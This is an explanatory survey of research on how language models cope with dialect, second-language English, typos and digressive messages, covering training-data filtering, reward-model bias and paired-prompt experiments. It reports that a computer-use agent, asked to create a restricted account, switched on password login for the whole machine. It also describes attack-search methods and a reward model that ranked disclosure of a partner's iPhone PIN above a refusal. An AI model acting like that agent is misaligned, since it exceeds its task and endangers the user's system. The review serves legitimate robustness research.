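# How well language models cope with unusual but harmless ways of communicating

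## What counts as an unusual but harmless message

An unusual but harmless message is one whose form is uncommon in a language model's training or test data and whose sender intends no harm. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, which lets it answer questions, draft letters or hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week. Many of these people write in dialect or in a second language, in fragments, at length and off the point, very literally, or in distress, rather than in edited, standard English.

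Suppose that a refrigerator fails overnight and its owner wants to know about the milk. Five people might ask as follows.

- Standard English: "My refrigerator stopped working last night and the milk is warm. Is it still safe to drink?"
- Dialect (African American Language): "My fridge went out last night and the milk warm. It still safe to drink?"
- Second-language English: "My refrigerator is not working since yesterday night and the milk became warm. It is still safe for drink?"
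- Fragments with typing errors: "frige died last nite. milk warm. stil safe??"
- A long digressive message: "My sister is staying with us, which is lovely, and this morning I went to make her coffee, she takes it with a lot of milk ever since she lived in Lisbon, and the fridge was silent, it must have died last night, and the milk was warm, so she laughed and had it black, but I haven't thrown the carton out and what I'd like to know is whether it's still safe to drink."

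Every version of the message says that the refrigerator failed last night and the milk has warmed, and asks whether the milk is safe. The right answer is always to pour it away. A rewritten prompt must still contain everything needed for the same correct answer, a condition researchers call meaning preservation. Versions of one request that differ only in style are called paired prompts. Digression is the difficult case because it adds facts, and a tester has to be able to argue that the details about the sister and Lisbon don't affect the answer.

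The missing "is" in the dialect version, "the milk warm", follows a grammatical rule. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, describe African American Language (other authors write African American Vernacular English, or AAVE) as a comprehensive and rule-governed variety, and this omission is one of the 17 grammatical constructions they looked for in training texts. Another is the habitual "be", as in "He be driving". "My fridge be going out" means that the refrigerator fails repeatedly. "Correcting" the sentence to "is going out" changes that meaning, and the two problems call for different advice.

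### Prompts, training and refusals

A prompt is the text that a user sends to a model. The developer of an application usually puts a system prompt before it, containing instructions that the user normally does not see. Models acquire their abilities in stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives standard definitions of these stages. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on material chosen for a particular task. Training data is the text used in any of these stages.

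One later stage is preference training, which engineers often call reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on those predictions. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) includes the demographics and selection of these annotators in what a training record should document, since each mark is one person's judgement. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, so this stage matters more than it once did.

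A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Developers teach models to refuse partly by fine-tuning them on examples of refusals. A safety filter is a separate classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories) that flags or blocks messages it classes as harmful. A harmless message that is refused, flagged or blocked is a false alarm. Refusals and filter blocks look much alike to the user but need different fixes, and authors do not always distinguish the terms. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) write of prompts that "activate aggressive safety filters" in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, but they ran both models on local machines, and the refusals most likely came from the models' own training.

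### Adversarial inputs, distribution shift and robustness

An adversarial input is one that someone searched for or crafted to make a model fail. In a textbook example from image recognition, small alterations to a picture of a stop sign led a classifier to label it a speed limit sign. The best-known kind for language models is the jailbreak, which Vassilev and colleagues define as an attack intended to get round the restrictions on a model's output. The person who typed "frige died last nite" was not trying to make the model fail. The message may still cause a failure (the next section gives the theoretical reasons), but Vassilev and colleagues do not cover failures outside adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy. The vocabulary of attacks therefore fits harmless messages badly. For example, Haq and Saldías use "dialect jailbreak" to describe a drop in refusals after dialect wording, although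 this effect involves no attacker.

Distribution shift, a more neutral idea, is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. A model trained mostly on edited web pages faces a shift in form when it receives messages typed hastily on a phone. New products and recent events also cause shift, so a standard sentence about last week's election can be further from the training data than a misspelled one about cooking.

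For ordinary users, the relevant sense of robustness is the degree to which a model's behaviour stays correct when the form of the input changes but its meaning does not. Consistency alone is not enough, because a model that told all five people to drink the milk would be consistent but wrong. In the security literature, robustness instead means the ability to withstand attacks.

One number rarely captures robustness. Suppose a model is tested on 100 paired prompts and answers 80 of the standard versions and 76 of the restyled ones correctly. The style gap, the difference between the two scores, is 4 points. Four answers could have gone from right to wrong, or twelve could have done so while eight others went from wrong to right. The flip rate, the share of pairs on which correctness changes in either direction, is 4% in the first case and 20% in the second. A model with the higher flip rate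 is much less dependable for any individual user.

### Levels of variation

Communication style is how a message is expressed, as distinct from its content. Style varies at several levels, and a message can depart from the standard at one or more of them.

| Level | The same request, varied at that level |
|---|---|
| Spelling and typing | "My refridgerator stoped working last nihgt and the milk is warm. Is it stil safe to drink?" |
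| Dialect grammar | "My refrigerator stopped working last night and the milk warm. It still safe to drink?" |
| Vocabulary | "The icebox conked out last night and the milk's gone warm. Is it still OK to drink?" |
| Organisation | "Can I still drink it? The milk, I mean. It's warm. The fridge stopped last night." |
| Directness and literalness | "The refrigerator stopped last night. The milk is warm. State whether it is safe to drink. Answer yes or no." |
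| Hedging | "I could be wrong, but I think the fridge may have stopped last night and the milk seems a bit warm, so perhaps it isn't safe to drink?" |
| Emotion | "I can't believe this, the fridge died last night and the milk is WARM, is it safe to drink or not??" |

Researchers classify unusual but harmless messages in different ways. Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, name syntax (sentence structure), lexicon (vocabulary), morphology (the forms of words) and sentiment, and they also count hedges. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, borrow five dimensions from a 1981 rubric for marking essays by learners of English as a second language: content, organisation, vocabulary, language use (chiefly grammar) and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation). They had a model translate Chinese prompts into English at four levels of proficiency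 on each dimension. At the lowest level, one request begins, "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". In the most fluent version, the friend is "going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates".

Marking language on a scale from low to high suits learners, who are aiming at a standard, but it suits dialect speakers poorly. "He be driving" would lose marks for grammar, even though it is correct in the speaker's dialect.

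The levels are also hard to change one at a time. When Zhou and colleagues asked for richer vocabulary, their checking software tended to detect more spelling errors too. Someone who types in fragments drops letters, articles and verbs, and usually "please" as well. A study that compares "standard" with "fragmentary" prompts may therefore show that these differences matter together, but not which of them matter.

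### Style, content and stated identity

If the owner of the refrigerator adds that a neighbour switches it off every night with a hidden device, the content of the message changes. An unusual belief is part of a message's content, however plainly or strangely the writer words it. A good answer might now address the neighbour as well as the milk, so a model that answers this message differently has not necessarily failed.

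Stated identity is information that users openly give about themselves in the prompt, such as "I am autistic" or "I left school at fourteen". It should not change the answer to the milk question. It may rightly change the answer to other questions, as a diagnosis of diabetes does when the user asks about diet, and it then counts as part of the message's content.

Haq and Saldías tested how models respond when users state their identity and, separately, when they write in a dialect associated with it. Some prompts carried a short biography in standard English ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"), with "White" or "Singaporean" in the same slot. Others gave no biography and put the instruction into AAVE or into Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore ("Eh, I need help with this leh"). The passage the model had to respond to was always the same. If answers to the "Black" and "White"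 biographies differ systematically, only the label can be the cause. If answers to the Singlish and standard instructions differ, the wording is the cause, but the difference may not come from dialect alone. The AAVE instruction, for example, opens with "Yo" and is much more casual than the standard one, so dialect and informality change together. The researchers wrote the prompts using a model's paraphrases and published descriptions of the dialects, without recruiting native speakers, and they limit their claims to how models respond to dialect cues.

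Prompts meant to differ in style can easily differ in content too. In the rubric that Zhou and colleagues use, a prompt at the top of the content scale has "specific, relevant details" and one at the bottom is vague or off-topic. A vague prompt may give the model less to work with, so a weaker answer to it is poor evidence that the model handles second-language English badly. The other four dimensions are closer to pure style, but prompts that vary along them can still differ in small facts. For example, the most fluent version of the request about Chinese food asks for a reply "to him", while the less fluent ones don't specify the friend's sex.

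Truong and colleagues guard against this by forbidding the rewriting model to add information, then using a language model to check that the reworded text still supports the correct answer. Their design introduces identity in a different way, through the rewriting model, which they told to write as, for instance, an elderly person or someone who had not finished high school. The models under test received the resulting text as a restyled task.

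Two levels in the table, hedging and emotion, can change what a message means as well as how it sounds. A hedge may be only good manners, or it may express real doubt about whether the refrigerator failed at all. Capital letters and exclamation marks in a complaint about warm milk are style, but if the writer says that she cannot cope any more, a model should respond to that as well as to the milk. Testers who vary hedging or emotion therefore have to decide beforehand whether the ideal answer stays the same. Otherwise they will mistake sensible adjustments for errors, or the reverse.

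Whether a study separates wording, content and self-description determines what it can show and what a developer should do about the results. If wording alone causes a gap, the developer has reason to train and test on more varied wording. A gap caused only by a label suggests a problem with what the model has learned to associate with that label. If the content differs, there may be nothing to fix. In ordinary life people vary in all three at once, so records of real conversations can show that some users get worse answers but will seldom show which difference is responsible.

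### Atypical for which model?

A message is atypical only relative to some variety of language. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) argues that every language model is a model of the variety its training texts represent, whether or not anyone chose it. The paper defines a variety as a population of texts distinguished by the social background of the people who produce them (dialect), the situation in which they do so (register) and the time (period). Even one person's language is a variety, called an idiolect. This is a conceptual argument, not a measurement, but it gives "atypical" a usable meaning. Sentence fragments, for example, are normal in text messages but rare in encyclopedias. This year's slang is ordinary among teenagers, but a model whose training data ends two years ago won't have seen it.

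Deas and colleagues report that in 12 public collections of mainly English text, of the kind developers used to train open models such as T5 and OLMo, a classifier assigned between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents to African American Language. In a further collection, restricted to educational material, the share was 0.0009%. These figures are rough. Three native speakers of the variety read a sample of the texts so classified from one collection, C4, and found identifiable features of it in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names. The classifier's count for C4, at least, therefore probably includes many documents that are not in African American Language.

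The people who compile the data create some of this rarity. C4 is available with or without a block list that removes pages containing certain words. According to Deas and colleagues, the list removes roughly 8% of all documents and 37% of those classified as African American Language. Millions of people ordinarily talk this way, so their language is unusual only relative to the dataset.

The definition of an atypical message refers to both training data and test data, which can differ. Truong and colleagues observe that the benchmarks developers use to compare models consist mostly of formal, standardised prose. If a style were common in training but missing from every test, nobody would know how well models handle it.

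A group whose writing models rarely see does not necessarily have a single style of its own. Research on neurodivergent communication illustrates this. "Neurodivergent" is an umbrella term for people whose minds work differently from what their society treats as the norm, and it covers autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), among much else. In the essay *Neurodivergent Pragmatics*, Marocchini, a psycholinguist who is herself neurodivergent, objects that descriptions of "neurodivergent communication" as literal, direct and given to monologue really describe autistic communication. She argues that the full range of neurodivergent people includes direct and tangential speakers, people who take very short or very long turns, and people who are blunt or excessively polite. Many also use the same strategies as everyone else.

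Her essay contains no measurements, so it cannot establish that variation inside such groups exceeds variation between them. If it does, knowing a writer's group would barely help a tester predict the length of the next message. For example, the average message might be 40 words in one group and 55 in another, while individuals in both write anything from 3 words to 400.

Marocchini also draws on the "double empathy problem", a term from the sociologist Damian Milton, who argued in 2012 that the communication difficulties usually ascribed to autistic people are misunderstandings in both directions between autistic and non-autistic people. An autistic woman in a focus group Marocchini helped run said that conversations with other neurodivergent people, especially those with ADHD, could jump between topics like parkour, and that she enjoyed this. Someone who writes this way to a model trained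 mainly on orderly prose is sending it a digressive prompt.

The label on a test prompt should therefore name a feature of the writing. A tester can check whether a prompt is very literal or wanders, but not whether it is "autistic". Truong and colleagues take this approach, warning that their personas do not show how any demographic group writes and reporting the linguistic features associated with poor scores, such as simpler sentences and more hedges.

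## The theoretical case: how such messages resemble adversarial inputs

A harmless message such as "frige died last nite" and a jailbreak may both be unlike most of the text a model was trained on. The theoretical reason to study them together is that both may fall in the same weak regions of the model, meaning sets of wordings that often lead it to wrong answers. Millions of people write in their own ways, so some of their messages land in these regions by chance, while attackers search for them by trying one wording after another and keeping whatever brings them closer to a failure.

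If this is right, methods for finding attacks could also find ordinary users' wordings that models handle badly. But it could be wrong, because attacks may work only with wordings that nobody would write by accident, and a dialect may make many answers slightly worse without causing any failure an attacker would want.

### Average users, the worst-served group and the worst wording

Loss measures how bad an answer is. In the simplest case it is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. Suppose users fall into k groups by how they write, and every group asks the same mixture of questions. Group i makes up a share pᵢ of users and has an expected loss rᵢ. For each request q, let W(q) be the set of permitted rewordings and L(w) the loss on wording w.

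- Expected loss over all users: A = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₖrₖ. Each group counts in proportion to its size.
- Expected loss for the worst group: G = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₖ).
- Maximum loss over all permitted rewordings: M = the average, over requests q, of the largest L(w) for w in W(q). The tester takes the wording on which the model does worst for each request, then averages over requests.

A cannot exceed G because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. G cannot exceed M because, on any one request, a group's expected loss is an average over the wordings its members use, and this average cannot exceed the loss on the worst permitted wording. This second step assumes that W(q) includes every wording the groups use. It also assumes that the groups ask the same things, since a group with much harder questions could have an error rate above M.

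Suppose that 90% of users write standard English and get wrong answers 2% of the time, while 10% write in a dialect and get them 6% of the time. Then A is 2.4% and G is 6%. If 35% of requests have at least one permitted rewording that the model answers wrongly, then M, which an attack-based score estimates, is 35%. From M alone, a reader could conclude that no group's error rate was above 35%, but not whether the dialect group's was 0.1%, 6% or 34%.

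A low M would mean a low failure rate for every group. But a search seldom tries every wording, so the failure rate it finds is usually below M. In this example, a weak search might find failures for only 4% of requests, which is lower than the dialect group's actual failure rate.

### Failures too rare for a random test

If a model fails on 1 message in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 messages has about a 90% chance of containing no failures (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). A tester would need about 30,000 random messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At the same rate, the model would fail about 1,000 times a day in a service that receives 10 million messages daily, and an attacker would need to find only one failure.

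The calculation changes if the failures cluster. If they all occur in one style that accounts for 1 message in 1,000, the model fails on a tenth of the messages in that style. A tester who collected 30 of those messages would see at least one failure about 96% of the time. Knowing which styles to sample can therefore partly replace a search.

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for harmless instructions that lead computer-use agents (language models that operate a computer for a user) to behave harmfully. A language model proposed a harm that might occur during an ordinary task and slightly changed the instruction. The agent then carried out the task, and the system revised the wording based on the result, while keeping it realistic and benign. In one case, an agent asked to create a restricted account switched on password login for the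 whole machine. The search drew harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku, a 2025 model, for up to 72.5% of the starting instructions about operating systems. Many of the wordings that caused harm did so with other agents too.

That percentage is the success rate of a search, so it does not measure how often users would encounter such behaviour. The rewordings also exploited weaknesses such as underspecified instructions, so some changed what the user had asked for as well as how they asked for it. The study shows that an ordinary-looking instruction can lead to a serious failure, but it does not show that dialect or bad spelling would do so.

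### From attacks to tests of ordinary variation

Researchers were using attack methods on behalf of ordinary users before ChatGPT existed. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) examines inflections, the changes in a word's form that mark such things as tense and number, which second-language speakers often vary. A program called Morpheus went through each noun, verb and adjective in a sentence, tried its other inflected forms and kept the one that most increased the model's loss, stopping when the model failed. When Morpheus changed "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", a model that had correctly answered "2018" found no answer in the passage.

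The researchers also changed inflections at random, so we can compare sampling with search. The first two rows below give F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, on answerable reading questions. The third gives BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

| Model and task | Original text | Random inflections | Searched inflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, reading questions | 81.2 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
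| SpanBERT, reading questions | 88.5 | 84.9 | 69.5 |
| Transformer-big, English to French | 43.2 | 30.4 | 20.6 |

Random changes lowered BERT's score by 7 points, and Morpheus's search lowered it by 24. Neither figure measures the loss a real learner would suffer, because learners do not choose verb endings at random, let alone to defeat a model. Tan and colleagues asked online workers to judge a sample of the most damaging sentences. The workers thought a human could have written about 95% of them, but native speakers of US English judged that 14% of the reading questions in the sample were not written by a human. The researchers acknowledged that Morpheus finds errors that defeat a model rather than the errors second-language speakers make.

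Two further results bear on whether sampling and search reach the same weak regions. BERT scored 72.2 on sentences that had made an older model fail, only slightly below its score with random inflections, so most of the damage in a searched sentence was specific to the model under attack. On the other hand, after SpanBERT was trained on randomly varied sentences, weighted towards the inflections that had caused trouble, a new search lowered its score by 4 points instead of 19. One would expect this protection if sampled and searched variations overlap.

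A year later, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021) turned this approach into a general procedure in *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*. The tester chooses one kind of ordinary variation, such as spelling or grammar, and generates a set of candidate rewordings for each example. An average-case test records the model's mean score over the candidates, and a worst-case test records its lowest. The worst-case test differs from a general attack because it uses only one kind of variation, while a general attack often changes several things at once and produces unnatural text.

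In an average-case test, the candidates must occur about as often as they do in real use. A worst-case test needs only a list of possible candidates, so it is practical where nobody has counted how a group writes. Its result doesn't show how often those candidates occur. Tan and colleagues also warned that artificial examples might fall outside the language they are meant to represent, and doubted whether a program could guarantee that every sentence it generated was real African American English.

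Which rewordings are permitted depends on the task. The 2021 paper gives the hypothetical example of software that marks the work of students in Singapore. A misspelled ordinary word should not affect the mark for a history answer, but a grammatical error should affect the mark in a grammar test.

BERT and the other systems in these experiments are outdated, and their scores do not describe current models. The distinction between average and worst-case performance still applies. Truong and colleagues' method of rewriting by persona is closer to sampling, and they found styles that scored badly across all the models they tested, while Jones and colleagues searched for individual failures.

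### Why unusual wording might cause failures

The mechanism is most concrete for misspellings. Before a language model processes a message, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model learns about each token from the contexts in which it occurs. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is a single token, but the misspelling "youneg" splits into "you" and "neg". In another, from *LiteToken* (2026), "asssembly" splits into "ass" and "sembly", and the second piece is so rare that a model may have learned little about it.

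*TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that those that keep most words whole tend to be more vulnerable to character errors, because one wrong character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Models answered more questions correctly on text with such errors when they used LiteToken, a method that removes rarely used leftover tokens from a tokenizer's vocabulary. This is evidence that tokenization is a cause of the vulnerability.

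Odd token splits are probably not the whole explanation. The experiments in *Broken Tokens?* (2025) kept the spelling and changed only the splits, down to single letters. Models that had only been pre-trained produced incoherent text, but models in the OLMo2 and Tulu3 families could cope after fine-tuning on example answers. Chat assistants have normally had this kind of fine-tuning. A typing error can also mislead a model without causing an unusual split, as when someone types "form" for "from".

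Rarity in the training data is a broader explanation. Besides using block lists like the one for C4, developers often use a classifier to score how closely a web page resembles texts they consider good, and discard low-scoring pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI described for its 2020 model, GPT-3. The filter scored pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and popular web pages. They applied it to 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, doubling the length raised the score by about 9 percentage points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by about 5. Messages to a chatbot are usually short and full of "I" and "you", both of which went with lower scores in this study.

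School newspapers from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest (a doubling of local home values was associated with 1 extra point), and the school and area characteristics together explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, so the scores did not reflect accuracy.

Such a bias can run in other directions. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a classifier gave higher scores to shorter texts because its reference texts were shorter than the web pages. The pattern is more consistent for dialect. Deas and colleagues examined 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American Language. The block list for C4 also changed which features of the dialect remained. Before blocking, the feature their software detected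 most often was a missing "is", as in "the milk warm". It was far less common afterwards.

Neither group tested whether a model trained on the filtered text served dialect speakers worse. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding dialect text instead. Three small open models were trained further on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English, then fine-tuned to follow instructions. On language tasks reworded into African American English, Qwen3-8B improved from 56.1 to 65.6, Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 52.8 to 43.7. The added text included varieties such as Indian and Nigerian English rather than concentrating on the dialect in the test, and the models also did worse on standard English tasks. The rarity of dialect in training data remains a plausible cause of poor performance, but adding dialect text did not reliably help.

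Preference training could introduce a bias of its own. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 open reward models, based on language models such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used a set of rules to translate all the text into African American Language. A reward model is correct if it scores the better answer higher. Every model was less accurate on the translated text, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that disclosed a partner's iPhone PIN, but reversed the ranking when the translation dropped "is" from the question.

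All 17 reward models also scored answers in mainstream English above the same answers translated into African American Language, even when the prompt was in African American Language. Preference training with these models would therefore push assistants towards answering in mainstream English, which is not necessarily worse for speakers of African American Language. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which these speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

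The results on text written by people were mixed. Nine reward models scored the African American Language versions higher, six scored the mainstream versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. This is a weak test because the texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, which reward models do not normally score. Even so, the mixed results suggest that the models may have been partly penalising awkward machine translation. The study also did not train any assistants with these reward models, so it does not show how much of the bias would reach users.

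A model may also fail when it recognises a style very well, so unfamiliarity cannot explain every failure. Truong and colleagues review research establishing that age, education and occupation affect how people write. A model trained on such writing can learn to associate a style with the kind of person who uses it, and answer accordingly. Painter and colleagues cite earlier work in which models attached racial stereotypes to dialect, even after preference training.

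If unfamiliarity is the cause, random errors should do as much damage as equally rare dialect, but if a model is responding to the presumed writer, the dialect should do more. A later section describes an audit that distinguishes these explanations. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) found in 16 models of up to 70 billion parameters that refusal can also depend partly on the surface grammar of a request.

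### Where users and attackers differ

Attackers study each response and change their wording to find what works best, and a single success may be enough. Ordinary users who change how they write do so to get a better answer, not to find the wording on which a model does worst. Mire and colleagues mention speakers of African American Language who switched to mainstream English before addressing a system and found the extra effort frustrating.

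Some people write every message in the same unusual style. Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 1% of messages in standard English and 5% in another style. Over 20 messages, the chance of at least one wrong answer is about 18% for someone who writes in standard English and 64% for someone who writes in the other style. This assumes that errors are independent, which is probably too optimistic, because someone who doubts an answer and asks again in the same style may well get the same error. An attacker, by contrast, would use each failed attempt to choose the next one.

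The harm also falls on different people. A successful jailbreak gives attackers what they wanted and usually harms someone else. But if a model wrongly tells the owner of the broken refrigerator that the milk is safe, the owner drinks it and may never learn that rewording the question would have brought a better answer.

A developer therefore has reason to rank failures differently for security than for serving ordinary users. A strange string of characters that defeats a model's safeguards is urgent for security, even if no ordinary user will ever type it. A 4-point gap in performance on a dialect is of little use to an attacker, but it affects everyone who writes in that dialect. Some defences also bring the two aims into conflict. A filter that blocked oddly worded messages might stop some attacks, but it would also shut out people for whom that wording is normal.

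## Experiments that reword the same request

Paired prompts are the most direct way to test whether unusual wording harms a model's answers. A tester takes a prompt with a known right answer, rewrites it in another style, checks that the meaning is unchanged, and compares the model's answers to the two versions. Because the tester decides which prompts change style, a gap in accuracy cannot be due to harder questions from people who write in that style.

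Pairing also makes small gaps easier to detect. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 standard prompts correctly and 78% of the restyled versions, with 60 answers going from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. The standard error of the 2-point gap, a measure of how far chance alone might move it, is about 1 point. With two unrelated sets of 1,000 questions, it would be about 1.8 points, and a 2-point gap could easily be due to chance.

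Rewriting a prompt can introduce errors, whatever the style. For example, a program told to paraphrase a coding question may drop a variable name. A good design therefore has the same program also rewrite each prompt in standard English, so that the tester can compare two rewrites rather than a rewrite with the original.

### Fluency in a second language

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published an experiment based on real requests to chatbots for help with writing tasks such as emails, summaries, editing and fiction. Qwen3-32B, an open model, translated the Chinese requests into English at set levels of fluency. Each request had up to 14 versions: ten with a random mixture of levels across the marking rubric's five dimensions, and four with the same level on all five. The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 English prompts.

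The researchers drew 5,000 of these prompts at random and gave them to 34 models that anyone can download. The models were released between 2024 and 2026 and had from 0.8 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An LLM judge, Qwen3.8-27B, scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers gave the judge a fluent reference translation of the request instead of the version the model had received, so that clumsy wording in the prompt could not lower the score.

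Most of the 5,000 prompts have no other version of the same request beside them in the sample. The main analysis is therefore a regression, a method that estimates how much each factor contributes when several vary at once, and not a comparison of pairs:

quality = a + b₁ × content + b₂ × vocabulary + b₃ × grammar + b₄ × mechanics + b₅ × log₁₀(model size) + other terms

The other terms cover the model's family and the lengths of the prompt and answer. Each fluency score runs from 1 to 4. One step up the scale was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality, depending on the dimension. That is between a fifth and two-thirds of the gain associated with a tenfold increase in model size, which was about 0.21 points. If the effects add up as the equation assumes, moving from the bottom to the top on all four dimensions would correspond to a gain of roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points.

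The comparison with model size makes the effect sound large, but a tenfold increase in size adds only 0.21 points out of 5. That is a small difference, since a model with 10 billion parameters is usually far more capable than one with 1 billion. Either these writing tasks are easy enough for small models, or the judge's scores do not separate good answers from mediocre ones very well. Holding answer length constant may also hide part of both effects, if weaker models or clumsier prompts lead to answers that are too short.

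Prompts with thin content, loose organisation or a narrow vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses. Models did not copy their users' spelling mistakes, and the fluency of a prompt had little connection with the number of spelling and grammar errors that software counted in the answer. Someone who asks for a job application in simple, disordered English may therefore get back a correctly spelled application that is still simple and disordered.

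This second result comes from only three models (Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B). Better grammar and mechanics in the prompt also went with slightly worse writing in the answer. Good spelling is unlikely to be the cause. It is more likely that the five scores overlap too much for the regression to separate their effects. The researchers dropped organisation from the regression on answer quality for this reason, but kept it here. Models probably mirror something about the prompt, but the evidence that they mirror its organisation in particular is weaker.

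It is unclear how much of the gap in quality is due to style. Differences in content are partly differences in substance, so their effect is weak evidence about style. Human raters gave 100 of the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, which is a good score, but some translations may still have lost details. The judge scored answers against the complete request, so a model could lose marks for omitting a detail that was missing from the translation it received.

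The results for mechanics are better evidence, because spelling and punctuation seldom carry information that the answer needs. Mechanics had one of the larger effects, which persisted when the researchers compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, again using the three models. In the same comparison, organisation had almost no effect on quality. These results fit poorly with the researchers' conclusion that surface mistakes matter less than vocabulary and organisation.

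The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the average of two human raters on 100 answers. (A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) Random errors by the judge would only weaken a measured link between fluency and quality, but a consistent preference could create one. For example, if the judge gives higher scores to elaborate vocabulary, it will mark down a plain answer that a learner of English might find more useful.

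The experiment also covers only the first answer in a conversation. A user who receives a dull email can ask for a better one. Zhou and colleagues accept this but argue that the extra turns burden people who already find writing in English laborious, though the size of that burden is unknown.

### Twelve hundred personas

Truong and colleagues reworded questions from established benchmarks, which come with reference answers. They started with 100 short descriptions of people, such as a taxi driver switching to electric cars or a collector of old jazz records. They combined each description with each of 12 attributes covering native language, education, age, and gender or sexuality, which made 1,200 personas. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3-32B rewrote the questions as each persona might have written them, and also in standard English for comparison.

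Ten open Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen models from 2024 and 2025 then answered questions on three tasks. CoQA tests reading comprehension, CosmosQA tests common sense with multiple-choice questions, and DS-1000 tests the ability to write short programs that analyse data. The researchers ranked the personas by how well the models did on each persona's rewrites and compared the top and bottom quarters.

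| Task | Average gap between best and worst quarters, relative | Qwen-3-32B, best to worst | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 20% | 0.14 to 0.12 (similarity to the reference answer) | 0.84 |
| CosmosQA | 11% | 0.78 to 0.73 (accuracy) | 0.07 |
| DS-1000 | 28% | 0.18 to 0.12 (accuracy) | 0.44 |

Truong and colleagues describe the gaps of 20, 11 and 28 as percentage points in the text of their paper, but the chart's caption describes them as relative changes. The caption must be right, because one of Qwen-3-32B's accuracy scores was 18%, which cannot fall by 28 points. In absolute terms, this model lost 5 points on common sense and 6 on programming. The programming loss is serious because a third of the correct programs disappeared, while the common-sense loss is about one extra wrong answer in 20.

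The top and bottom of a ranking of 1,200 noisy scores reflect luck as well as style, so some gap would appear even if personas made no difference. Luck should not recur from one model to the next, which makes the correlations in the last column a useful check. On CoQA, a persona that did badly with one model nearly always did badly with the others. On CosmosQA, a persona's score with one model barely predicted its score with another, so much of the gap there may be due to chance or specific to a single model.

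Truong and colleagues suggest that harder tasks are more sensitive to style. Flaws in the rewritten texts could also have hurt all the models, since they all read the same ones. In one published example, the rewrite changes "Shanghai" to "China" and "last October" to "a while back", and omits the names Nicole and Lucy. No model could recover those names, however well it understood the style.

The researchers checked the meaning of the rewrites, but they kept a passage if at least 75% of its questions passed, so up to a quarter of them might have been unanswerable. They found no meaningful difference when they kept only the questions that passed, so missing facts are less likely to explain the whole gap.

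Scoring by similarity is also a concern because the reference answers for CoQA use the words of the original passage. If the rewrite says "tablet" where the original said "iPad", a model that correctly answers "a tablet" will match the reference less closely. Every model would lose marks on the same personas, which is consistent with the 0.84 correlation. Multiple-choice questions do not have this problem, and the correlation on them was close to zero. The DS-1000 results are harder to explain this way because the score depends on whether a program is right, so the moderate correlation there is probably the best evidence that several models handle the same styles badly.

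Fourteen personas ranked in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three tasks. If the rankings had been independent across models and tasks, the expected number would have been about 0.01, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Nine of the 14 had not finished high school, and four were elderly. Gemma-3-27B did badly on 12 of them even though it had helped write the texts. Being able to write in a style evidently did not ensure that the model could answer prompts in that style well.

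The texts are more informative than these labels, which describe only what the rewriting models imagined. In the CoQA rewrites, the worst quarter of personas wrote at about an eighth-grade level (for readers aged 13 or 14), and the best wrote at an eleventh- to twelfth-grade level. The worst also used slightly more hedges, 1.39 per text against 1.10. But the original CoQA passages had a grade level of 8.75 and 1.83 hedges per text. Plain sentences and hedges are therefore normal in the benchmark, and the comparison cannot show that either caused the low scores.

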